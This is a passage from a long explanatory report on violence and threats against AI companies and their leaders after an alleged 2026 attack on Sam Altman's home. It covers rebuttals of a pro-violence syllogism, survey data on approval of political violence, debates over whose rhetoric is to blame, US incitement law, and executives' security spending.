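3. If something will be terrible for humanity, people should do everything they can to stop it.
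4. Political violence stops things, because it makes the public take a problem seriously and frightens those who are causing it.
5. So people who believe that developers will build superintelligence should use violence.

The friend, who was not planning to attack anyone, found the conclusion so horrifying that he insisted superintelligence must be impossible. Critics of the AI safety movement often reason in a similar way, treating the warning as false because its conclusion is ugly. Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), calls this a fallacy, since a danger is no less real because somebody might use it to justify a crime.

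The argument's first and fourth premises contradict each other. If developers will certainly build superintelligence, as the first premise states, then violence cannot stop them, and the fourth premise is false. If they might not build it, then something can stop them, and it could be a law or a treaty. People who accept the risk mostly agree with something like the second premise and reject the third and fourth.

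#### Violence would not stop development

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the work does not depend on any one person, company or city. If an executive gave up, the company's owners would appoint another. If a company closed, its researchers would find jobs elsewhere and its rivals would buy its chips. An unsafe superintelligence built in Iceland would still kill people in California, so a ban has to cover the whole world to work.

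He contrasts this with a campaign against coal, where each power station prevented leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, so even partial success helps. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would save no one. It would delay everyone's death by less than 5% of the remaining time, because research does not speed up or slow down in proportion to the number of researchers. He compares violence to a desperate parent killing puppies in the hope of saving a child with cancer, and says that "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer".

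*Taking Political Violence Seriously* objects to the comparison because killing puppies has no connection with cancer, whereas frightening researchers might delay their work. A person drawn to violence would therefore not recognize their own reasoning in it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguished the claim that violence does not help at all from the claim that it helps less than peaceful methods. The second claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to defeat the argument for violence, since someone who wants to prevent extinction should choose what works best.

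The essay then concludes that halting the field through violence would be harder than negotiating a worldwide ban, because thousands of people would have to agree to mass murder and keep the secret. Supporters of a ban can work in the open and build up to it through smaller laws.

#### Violence discredits the cause

Campaigners also expect violence to make extinction more likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many ways this could happen. Politicians would refuse to meet anyone connected with the movement. Governments would move decisions about AI into secret meetings run by defense agencies. Companies would cancel outside audits and treat employees who raise concerns as security risks, and careful researchers would avoid a field associated with terrorism. Frightened executives might speed up their work. Violence could also alienate China's government, which does not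 tolerate violence by private groups and whose cooperation any worldwide agreement would need.

These predictions are plausible, but the essay offers little evidence for them. Chenoweth's research on campaigns against governments applies only loosely. Experiments in which people read news stories about real or invented protests are a closer test. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay summarized Orazani and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of such experiments. Reading about nonviolent protest made people modestly more favorable to the protesters' cause, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about violent protest made them less favorable by 0.04 of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from no effect.

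So the experiments support the view that violence loses the benefits of peaceful protest, but they don't show that it seriously damages the cause. Another commenter argued that the experiments would miss the effects of intimidation, since a successful violent group can frighten people out of criticizing it. He also suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish results that favor violence. Both objections have some merit, but people reading a news story in a laboratory also don't feel the fear and grief that a real killing would cause, and those feelings might well turn them further against the cause.

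People also disagree about whether the public would blame the whole movement for violence by a few. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence* thought that violent campaigners would form a separate faction, as radical environmentalists did without much effect on mainstream groups. By contrast, *You Can't Trust Violence* argues that a small number of arsons and acts of sabotage gave rise to the word "ecoterrorist" and made environmentalists in general seem more extreme than they were. Five months after the attack on Altman's home, 48% of Americans supported a pause. The attack has not obviously destroyed support for one, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

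#### Violence is wrong in itself

Mowshowitz writes that violence would be immoral even if it worked. After the attack, PauseAI said that violence "is antithetical to everything we stand for" and wished Altman and his family safety, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Lozano and Oyekanmi report that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

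This reply is that the third premise is wrong, because "do everything you can" has no limits, and most people think some things are wrong to do even for a very good end. The law allows people to use force to defend others, but generally only when the threat is immediate and the force is necessary to stop it. An executive asleep at home is not about to kill anyone, and attacking him cannot be necessary if it would not prevent the disaster. The moral reply therefore depends partly on the practical one.

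Yudkowsky argued in an older essay that among humans the ends do not justify the means, because people are good at persuading themselves that breaking a moral rule will benefit everyone, especially when it would also bring them power or importance. A person who concludes that he ought to kill for the good of humanity should therefore suspect that his reasoning is wrong before he suspects that the rule is.

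Critics accuse Yudkowsky of inconsistency for opposing private violence while wanting states to enforce a ban by force if necessary. He replies that lawful force is predictable and avoidable because people can stay safe by obeying the law, whereas they have no such protection from strangers who decide for themselves whom to punish. One reader asked what should happen if the law refuses to act because the industry has too much influence over it. Yudkowsky's practical argument against violence still applies, since a government's failure to act does not make a private attack any more effective, but the question shows how despair about politics can lead someone to reconsider violence after rejecting it.

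Campaigners disagree about whether to emphasize moral or practical objections to violence. *Taking Political Violence Seriously* calls violence immoral but argues that condemnation will not persuade people who think the stakes outweigh ordinary morality. Mowshowitz complains that when campaigners explain why violence would fail, opponents accuse them of having no moral objection to it. There is good reason to give both objections, because someone might set aside a purely practical one if they became convinced that a particular attack would work, while a purely moral one does little to persuade a person who has already decided that morality requires the attack. Nobody has tested whether either objection changes the minds of people seriously considering violence, and such people are unlikely to say so in online comments.

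### How few believers act

The United States has about 260 million adults. Suppose that 10% of them, or 26 million people, expect AI to cause human extinction, and that two of them carry out an attack in a given year. The chance that any one believer carried out an attack that year would be one in 13 million.

Suppose also that only believers attacked AI companies. A believer would then be ten times as likely to attack as the average adult. Belief would still be useless for picking out attackers, because only one in 13 million believers would attack. Even believers with a warning sign that made them a thousand times as likely to attack as other believers would each have a one in 13,000 chance of attacking.

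The example favors the idea that belief predicts violence, because it counts two attackers even though only one of the two known cases involved an alleged attack. Broader measures of fear make the odds even lower. The Quinnipiac University Poll in September found 38% of adults very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which would be about 99 million people. Two attackers among them would be about one in 50 million.

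More believers could still mean more attacks. If the share of believers tripled to 30% and each was as likely to act as before, the expected number of attacks would rise from two a year to six. But the new believers might hold the belief less strongly than people who had sought out the subject years earlier. If each new believer were only a tenth as likely to act, the expected number would rise to 2.4. Attacks could also increase without new believers if existing ones became more certain or more desperate.

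With so few attacks, it would take years to tell these possibilities apart. If attacks happen independently at an average of two a year, about one year in seven will have none and about one in seven will have four or more, just by chance. Four attacks in one year would look like a wave, and people would search for a cause, even if the underlying rate had not changed.

### Imitation

Publicity about one attack may also lead to another. Lubrano writes that attacks on people in the technology industry follow the anarchist principle of "propaganda of the deed", in which the attacker hopes to inspire others by example. This is partly why he warns that others may imitate the attack on Altman's home. He also writes that in spring 2025 anarchist blogs called for attacks on Tesla, and attackers then struck dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. Those attackers may have been answering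 the call as much as copying one another.

People can imitate an attack that was motivated by a different grievance from their own. Federal prosecutors allege that in April 2026 Chamel Abdulkarim burned down the warehouse where he worked in Ontario, California, because of low pay. He did not mention AI, but in a recorded phone call he allegedly compared his actions to Thompson's killing.

Cases like these show that some attackers admire earlier ones, but not that they would have stayed peaceful without the example. Researchers have looked for statistical evidence of imitation in mass killings, which are common enough to analyze this way. In 2015 the mathematician Sherry Towers and colleagues found that the chance of a mass killing with guns in the United States rose for about 13 days after a previous one, and that each led to at least 0.3 more on average. In 2018 Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek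 examined American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, found no good evidence of short-term imitation, and concluded that the apparent clusters could be due to chance.

Neither result is easy to apply to attacks on executives, which are much rarer and usually take more planning. Moreno-Gama allegedly acted 16 months after Thompson's death, so a method that looks for effects within two weeks would have missed any influence the death had on him. Researchers also cannot begin a similar study without a reliable count of anti-technology attacks.

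### Do people approve of attacks?

Believing that much of the public would approve might encourage an attacker. About a week after Thompson's death, 17% of American voters polled by Emerson College called the killer's actions acceptable. Among voters aged 18 to 29, 41% did. That poll concerned one notorious killing in an industry that many people hate, and polls about violence more generally find much less approval. In May 2026, 7% of the 504 adults in Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026) said it was acceptable to assault someone for a political cause they agreed with, and 86% called it unacceptable. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), 5% of 1,115 adult citizens thought politicians were sometimes justified in calling for violence against their enemies. None of these polls covered AI executives.

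Young adults also condemn violence less firmly than older people, according to PRRI's *Political Violence Webinar Slides 2026* (2026). In a late 2025 survey, more than 80% of people aged 65 and over completely disagreed that killing a political opponent could be justified, compared with no more than 62% of people under 30. The remaining under-30s include people who "mostly" disagreed and people who chose the middle answer, so they did not all think such a killing could be justified.

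Even the low figures are probably too high. In 2022 the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues published *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, based on four survey experiments with 4,904 people. They found that some respondents pay little attention and choose answers almost at random, while others read "violence" or "force" more broadly than the researchers intended, perhaps to include pushing and shoving at a protest. When the team described specific acts and allowed for inattention, the median estimate of support fell from 18.5% in earlier research to 2.9%. Nearly all respondents wanted prosecutors to charge the attacker.

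Inattentive respondents distort a survey's results most when true support is low. If one in ten people in Verasight's sample had chosen at random between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", about 5% of the sample would have seemed to approve of assault even if nobody did, which would account for most of the 7%.

On September 24, 2025, Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist at Ohio State University, asked 502 Americans two questions from a recent YouGov poll, then had an AI interviewer ask them about their answers (*Support for Violence in the U.S.*). *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, reports that far fewer people endorsed violence when questioned this way than in ordinary polls. In a 2025 Politico poll, 24% of people said violence was justified in some instances, but someone who gives that answer may be thinking of self-defense or a revolt against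 a dictator.

Approving of violence is also very different from committing it. Approval matters mainly because a potential attacker may see it. A few hundred people cheering in the comments under a news story are a tiny share of the public, but someone looking for moral permission is more likely to read those comments than a survey in which 86% of people condemn assault.

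## The dispute over whose words are to blame

Soon after the attack on Sam Altman's home, people argued about whose words had led to it. Some investors and officials blamed those who warn of extinction. Campaigners replied that their warnings were sincere and that they had always opposed violence. Others blamed the AI companies for describing their technology as unstoppable or for losing the public's trust. Nobody has shown that any one statement caused the attack, but some of the claims fit the known facts better than others.

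### Altman's post

On the afternoon of April 10, 2026, Altman published a blog post with a photo of his husband and their child. He wrote that he usually kept his family private but hoped the picture might deter "the next person". *The New Yorker* had published a long article about him that Monday. In a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he wrote that "words have power too" and mentioned "an incendiary article about me a few days ago". He said someone had told him the article made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI, and he had brushed this aside. He wrote that he was now awake in the middle of the night, thinking he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

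Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote the 16,000-word article, later discussed it on a podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, 2026). They had interviewed more than 100 people who knew how Altman did business. According to Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), a few defended him, but most called him power-hungry and manipulative. Mother Jones also described Altman's suggested link between Farrow and Marantz's article and the attack as unsubstantiated.

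In the rest of the post, Altman called fear and anxiety about AI "justified", said that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He later said he regretted his choice of words about the article, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the article fair and accurate.

The article is unlikely to have caused the attack. Moreno-Gama had reportedly talked about killing chief executives months earlier, and there is no evidence that he read it. The article was mainly about Altman's honesty, whereas Moreno-Gama's document was about extinction. Mowshowitz guesses that a likelier trigger was anxiety about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had just proved very good at finding security flaws in software, but there is no evidence for that either.

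### The case against warnings of extinction

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote two days after the attack that "doomers" needed to look at "what they have helped incite". Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, without naming a side. Both remarks appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

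The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. He argued that someone who keeps hearing from respected people that everyone will die, and that AI developers are attempting murder, may conclude that an attack is self-defense. He blamed wealthy donors for paying to spread the message, and editors for running it because frightening claims attract readers.

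Tan also wrote that Moreno-Gama had recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to others in PauseAI's community four months before the attack. In January, according to Tan, Moreno-Gama wrote on Substack, a newsletter site, that extinction was "nearly certain" and that people must deal with the threat first "and ask questions later". If Tan is right, Moreno-Gama had almost certainly come across Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But the criminal complaint does not mention the book, and three days after the attack the FBI said it still had work to do on a Substack account in his name.

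Tan overstated other parts of his case. He called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member with six community roles, while PauseAI says he had no role at all. Both may be partly right, because a "role" on Discord is often a label that users pick for themselves. Tan also wrote that Yudkowsky had "called for airstrikes on data centers", without mentioning that the 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, meant strikes by states to enforce an international ban. He also blamed the same ideology for the Indianapolis shooting, although the note left there was about data centers.

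Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has long criticized these groups, made a more careful argument. She told Goldman that young, anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". She acknowledged that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had never advocated violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Jordyn Abrams drew a similar conclusion from the study of extremism and argued that people should base what they say about AI on facts rather than fear.

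OpenAI's staff disagreed in public about how much to blame the company's critics. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", Fortune (2026) reported. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected to lumping all critics together as doomers and to suggesting that they should not voice their concerns. He softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks, according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

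### How campaigners replied

In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and argued that campaigns like its own make violence less likely. It wrote that people who are afraid for their future look for ways to act, and that it offers them protests, petitions and policy work. Without such groups, it expects more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. It also accused some commentators of using the attack to discredit everyone who campaigns for AI safety.

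The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the people who might have turned violent without a group to join. Mowshowitz, who shares PauseAI's fear of extinction, thought it was unwise for the group to present itself as the peaceful path and worried that doing so could inflame the situation. Some readers could take it as a hint that violence will follow if politicians ignore the group.

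Stop AI replied on April 14 by publishing its account of Moreno-Gama's question about violence. It also said it had removed its founders after "provocative statements regarding violence". One of them, Guido Reichstadter, had written in September 2024 that if people took precautions against AGI developers in proportion to the danger, many of those developers "would have a bullet put through their head" (Techdirt).

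Yudkowsky defended the right to give the warning. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on April 13, he accepted that leaders of a movement have some duty to ask their followers to behave, and said that he and others do ask. But he argued that no movement can get every follower to behave, because some people are mentally ill, and that society should not let important speech be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". He also argued that the more dangerous AI becomes, the more the public needs to be free to criticize it, including through journalism about individual executives.

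Tan had complained that Yudkowsky opposes violence only because it would not work. Yudkowsky does emphasize that argument. He says he does so because it answers everyone, whereas only some people would believe him if he said that campaigners are good people with morals. He also wrote that he did not want Altman to fear anything beyond the ordinary force of law, "nor fire in the night".

Mowshowitz argued that supporters of faster AI development have a problem with rhetoric too. Some of them say that because AI could cure diseases, anyone who delays it is a murderer. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, said that an investor had called for violence against him. If calling opponents murderers makes violence more likely, it presumably does so whichever side says it.

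### The industry's own words

AI companies and their leaders have themselves told the public that AI is dangerous. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* collected examples in reply to Altman's call for calm. In 2014 Elon Musk said "we are summoning the demon", and in 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer concluded that public disdain for AI "was not invented by journalists" and came partly from the people building the technology. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

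Executives also say AI will transform everyone's life, whether or not people want it to. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. This fits the theory that people are more likely to turn to violence after losing hope in lawful remedies. For example, a worker who hears that AI will take her job, and that no government can or should prevent it, has little reason to write to her representative.

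Lobbying may add to the despair. Altman wrote that the democratic process must stay more powerful than companies, but Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for some serious harms. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* quotes Lubrano telling The Guardian that "people affected are going to take action" if authorities are too busy to regulate or don't care enough.

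This explanation fits local fights over data centers better than the attack on Altman's home. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote to Altman that surviving would be a sign "to redeem yourself", so he seems to have thought that Altman could still change course. Someone who believed AI was unstoppable would have less reason to attack one executive. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Moreno-Gama was responding to sales talk or lobbying, although he may well have known that AI companies' leaders had warned of extinction.

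### Amodei and the crisis of trust

The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were turning the public against AI and adding to opposition to data centers, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei offered another explanation for public hostility to AI in a long post on X on August 15, 2026.

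Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but did not think that he or any other AI leader had caused it by talking about risks. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his view, ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", for reasons that go back decades. He thought advertising would not help, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. Until then, he argued, being honest about risks does not reduce public trust in companies and may even increase it (Ma, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, 2026).

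Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because he was defending himself. But the polls show deep distrust of AI companies' leaders, and more than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, according to Fortune (2026). Distrust also helps explain why people who have never thought about superintelligence oppose data centers.

Amodei was writing about public opinion, not violence. Distrust is too common to explain why one person attacks and millions do not. It may matter more when combined with fear. People who think AI is dangerous but trust the developers may leave the problem to them, while those who distrust the developers have more reason to blame them.

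### Comparing the explanations

All four explanations concern violence, so the same questions apply to each. The answers below are about the attack on Altman's home, the clearest case in which fear of extinction was the reported motive.

| Explanation | Did the speakers call for harm? | Did Moreno-Gama hear them? | How likely was the attack without this? | Does the truth of the claim matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
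| Warnings of extinction incite violence | Almost never, with a few exceptions | Yes | Less likely | Yes, because silence about a real danger could cost lives |
| Peaceful campaigning reduces violence | No, they forbade it | Yes | Unknown | Only a little, because peaceful outlets may help even if the fear is mistaken |
| The industry's talk of inevitable disruption creates despair | No | Probably | Unknown | Yes, because a false claim that AI is unstoppable discourages lawful opposition for no reason |
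| Distrust of companies causes hostility | No particular speaker | He may have shared the distrust | Unknown | Yes, because companies can only cure deserved distrust by behaving better |

Critics of the warnings have their best evidence on the second question. Moreno-Gama spent time where people discussed extinction, and he allegedly gave the fear of extinction as his reason. If he had never heard the idea, he would probably not have picked Altman, although someone in a mental health crisis might have found another target. But the idea would have spread without campaigners, because Altman and other executives had been repeating it since before PauseAI existed.

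He also heard campaigners reject violence. If their warnings influenced him, it is not obvious why their rules against violence did not, unless he was already inclined to ignore them. This weakens both the claim that campaigners' words made the attack predictable and the hope that condemning violence is enough to prevent it.

Much of the argument about rhetoric, in this case and more broadly, is an argument about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. A doctor who reports that a town's water is poisoned is not to blame if someone attacks the manager of the waterworks, provided that the doctor is right, or at least careful. People who think AI cannot cause extinction see a large risk of violence and no danger that would justify the warnings, while people who think extinction is likely consider the risk of violence small compared with everyone's death. People can still agree on some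 things without settling that question, for example that speakers should not overstate how sure they are.

### Incitement in American law

Krishnan's word "incite" also has a legal meaning, much narrower than its everyday one. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked about "revengeance" at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Prosecutors must therefore show intent, imminence and likelihood.

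Two later cases show how strict the test is. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected a protester who said the crowd would take the street "later", because he was not urging anyone to break the law at once. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), merchants had sued over a boycott in Mississippi. Charles Evers, a boycott leader, had told a crowd that anyone who broke the boycott would have their neck broken. The Court held that he was not liable for violence that came weeks or months later.

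Warnings that AI will kill everyone fall far short of this standard because they don't urge anyone to break the law. Even Reichstadter's sentence about a bullet would almost certainly be protected, because he wrote it in conditional form 19 months before the attack and there is no sign that he meant readers to act at once. Tan also quotes a man he identifies as a spokesman for the Center for AI Safety, who said on camera that people should go to the laboratories and "burn them down". That statement urges a crime, but it would be incitement only if it were also likely to make listeners act immediately, as it might be if he had said it to an angry crowd at a laboratory's door. Other laws cover true threats and asking a particular person to commit a crime.

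Moral responsibility is broader, because someone can be at fault for recklessness without intending harm. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay compared careless speakers to drunk drivers, who go to prison for deaths they did not intend but could have foreseen. The comparison only partly works, because a drunk driver kills people directly, while a speaker's words lead to violence only if someone else chooses to commit it. A warning might also have value to the public, unlike drunk driving.

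The term "stochastic terrorism" refers to public speech that makes it likely that someone will turn violent, though nobody can predict who. Tenobrus, a poster whom both Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz quote with approval, called the idea unfalsifiable and said people use it to silence opponents. The idea could in principle be tested by checking whether attacks rise after particular kinds of speech, but attacks on AI companies are too rare for that. Without such evidence, it makes more sense to judge speakers by what they said and could have foreseen than by what one listener did.

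The label "extremist" can also spread blame too widely. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) objects that the term "anti-tech extremism" lumps together people worried about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power. Lubrano, who helped popularize the term, has warned against using it this way and told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

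### What campaigners have done

PauseAI's moderators warned Moreno-Gama about one ambiguous message before the attack and banned him afterward. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group does with anyone it bans, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them. Tan accuses the group of deleting the messages. He also claims that moderators once removed a member's post complaining about violent language, and PauseAI's statement does not address that claim. Discord banned Moreno-Gama from its whole service (Lozano and Oyekanmi).

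Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message to avoid being associated with extreme views. Stop AI's rules forbid even joking about violence. After Kirchner disappeared, the podcaster John Sherman took down an interview with Kirchner and a documentary about Stop AI that had drawn 60,000 views, though Weiss-Blatt had kept copies. Removing them may keep admirers from finding them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check what campaigners said.

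Mowshowitz asked campaigners to change their language further by dropping "murderer", "evil", remarks such as "what did you expect", and claims that the laboratories "brought this on themselves" or that violence is the "inevitable result" of failing to stop them. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from AI. He thinks blaming the AI safety community is inappropriate, but he wants it to actively work to prevent radicalization.

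Groups can enforce such rules most easily on their own servers and staff. The rules do little about someone who reads a book, watches interview clips and never joins a group. Nobody has measured whether a ban or a change of wording makes violence less likely.

### What journalists have done

Some reporting after the attack increased the risk to Altman. Mowshowitz criticized a local news outlet for publishing Altman's home address and a photo of the house in an article about the April 12 shooting. There is no evidence that anyone used the information, but the public did not need it to understand the story.

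General guidelines already cover much of this. The Society of Professional Journalists, in its code of ethics, asks reporters to weigh the public's need for information against the harm that publishing it may do. The parents of a victim of the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, founded the No Notoriety campaign, which asks news organizations to limit their use of a killer's name and picture and not to publish self-serving manifestos. No widely used guidelines seem to deal specifically with attacks on AI companies. News organizations named Moreno-Gama and quoted his document, which helped readers judge his motive but also gave him some of the attention an attacker may want.

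The best evidence that restraint can help comes from coverage of suicide. In 1987, Vienna's newspapers agreed to report suicides on the subway less prominently and in less detail, and suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% within six months. Attacks on executives differ from suicides and are too rare for a similar test, but readers lose almost nothing when reporters leave out addresses and practical details. Reporters can also lower the risk of misplaced blame by distinguishing a group's members from people who only posted on its forum.

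## Guards, buildings and money: how companies protect staff

AI companies pay for guards, drivers and home security for a few senior executives, and protect most other staff by controlling who enters their offices. Publicly traded companies must report some of this spending to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so exact sums are available for a handful of people. Much of the spending began before the threats of late 2025 and 2026, and several of the most visible measures are a response to spying rather than to threats from the public. Hardly anyone has studied whether the measures work.

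### Executives at home and on the road

Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, describes personal protection, home surveillance and private cars with drivers for Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and their families. Lin cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. Amodei's security program also requires him to make some personal trips by private aircraft.

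Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, protects its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in much the same way. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists home security, security during personal travel, drivers, monitoring and private aircraft. Huang uses private aircraft for all business travel and repays Nvidia for personal flights.

Many technology founders used to refuse such protection because they wanted to live like ordinary people. James Hamilton, a former FBI agent who runs a security company, said in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* that clients now accept safe rooms and armored vehicles his profession has recommended for 20 years. He also tells them to remove as much personal information from the internet as they can, but to assume that a determined person will eventually find out where they live.

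Guards have also become more noticeable in public. A technology founder told The Information that he saw Huang in Manhattan in 2025 with a group of guards walking behind him, and that he noticed more security around the heads of the software companies Databricks and Shopify at industry events. He wondered whether he needed more protection himself. Courtney Yu, research director at the pay-data company Equilar, told Benefits and Pensions Monitor that boards also compare their security with competitors', so spending can spread between companies without any new threat.

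Executives still appear in public. Sam Altman spoke at a conference in Silicon Valley in November 2026, seven months after the attack on his home. The head of a company that is trying to attract investors, customers and political support would find it hard to stay out of sight, so companies have good reason to add guards at appearances instead of canceling them.

### The office and other employees

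Most known measures for ordinary employees protect them at work. A company can put guards in the lobby, limit which doors a badge opens and keep visitors out of staff areas. OpenAI has turnstiles and keeps its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. When the risk is higher than usual, a company can tell employees to stay inside, as OpenAI did during the lockdown of November 2025, or to work from home.

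OpenAI's advice that day to hide badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo cost almost nothing. It suits researchers and office staff better than chief executives, whose faces are already well known. Removing home addresses and telephone numbers from websites that sell personal data is also fairly cheap and could cover a whole workforce.

It is much harder to find out what companies spend on protecting ordinary staff. SEC rules require a listed company to report the pay and benefits of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other highest-paid executive officers, but companies include the cost of lobby guards in general expenses without listing it separately. A reader can therefore learn exactly what Anthropic spent on protecting the Amodeis but not what it spent on protecting everyone else. The missing figure is not evidence that it spent little.

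Large American companies have been extending personal security to executives just below the top. The Advisors' Blog's *Personal Security* (2026) summarizes a memo from Pay Governance, a firm that advises boards on pay. About 47% of S&P 500 companies now provide personal security to at least one senior executive besides the chief executive. The median value of these executives' security rose in a year from about $10,000 to $32,000, and a quarter of them received at least $143,000. Companies also increasingly mention online privacy services, removal of personal data and monitoring of home computer networks.

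Threats do not always target the people with the most protection. In April 2026, a rejected applicant allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees rather than the chief executive's family. Lin reports that police classified his posts as a terroristic threat but did not arrest him. In June, another man, who wanted a refund, threatened to bring a pistol to the company's office. If he had come, he would probably have met a guard or receptionist first.

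### The strike warning of August 2026

Many guards at AI companies work for contractors. On August 24 and 25, 2026, Anthropic told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay at home. Its security contractor, Allied Universal, had warned that guards might walk out (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*).

The Service Employees International Union, which represents many of the guards, said it had neither authorized a strike nor threatened one for that week. It had been negotiating with Allied Universal and other California security companies since April for higher wages, better health benefits and more training. The contractor may have misread the situation or been cautious. Neither company responded to requests for comment.

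The dispute had nothing to do with AI. The union represents thousands of guards across California, and Anthropic was one customer among many. But the warning alone sent office staff home for two days. Anthropic could manage this fairly easily because it generally requires employees to be in the office only a quarter of the time. It would have been harder for a laboratory or factory whose staff had to work on site.

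A company that hires a security contractor gets trained guards quickly and can add more after an incident, but it depends on the contractor's wages, training and labor relations. It may also become involved in the contractor's controversies. Maxwell reports that in 2025 Oakland withdrew a proposed contract with Allied Universal after learning that one of the company's subsidiaries worked with US immigration authorities. An AI company could employ its own guards, but it would have to negotiate with them itself.

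The case for giving guards more training is strong, because they often face danger first. One of the two alleged victims of attempted murder at Altman's home was a guard.

### What companies spend on executives

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on security spending on October 26, 2026, in the filing for its public share offering. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, checked the sums against that filing. Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on Dario Amodei's personal security in 2025, more than four times his salary of $654,167, and another $1,293,629 on security for his sister. In 2026 it also began providing security for Krishna Rao, its finance chief, but has not disclosed the cost.

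| Company | Period | Person | Reported cost | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | About $22.5 million | $8.5 million in direct costs and a $14 million allowance for him and his family |
| Alphabet | 2024 | Sundar Pichai | About $8.3 million | Personal security |
| Nvidia | January 27, 2025, to January 25, 2026 | Jensen Huang | $3.98 million | Home security, security on personal travel, consultants and drivers |
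| Anthropic | 2025 | Dario Amodei | $2.75 million | Personal security, without $97,055 for private flights |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Daniela Amodei | $1.29 million | Personal protection, home security and transport |

The companies count different things. Meta's figure in the table excludes the cost of private aircraft, which would bring its total to $25.1 million. Most of the figure in the table is an allowance, a fixed sum paid for additional protection, while Nvidia reports the cost of particular services. Even so, Meta clearly spends far more than the others. Benefits and Pensions Monitor reports that Meta's 2025 bill was larger than those of Google, Apple, Amazon and Netflix combined.

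Meta spends more on protection than any other AI developer, but this has little to do with recent fear of AI. In 2018 the company, then called Facebook, reported about $20 million for Zuckerberg's security, half of it as an allowance. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and few people outside the field had heard anyone say that AI might cause human extinction. But Zuckerberg was already one of the world's best-known businessmen, and many people blamed his company for misusing their data and spreading false news.

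#### Nvidia's fiscal years

Reports about Nvidia can mislead readers about when its security spending grew. Benefits and Pensions Monitor states that its costs rose from $690,000 in 2023 to $3.5 million in 2025, which many would take to mean that spending grew fivefold around the time of Brian Thompson's killing in December 2024.

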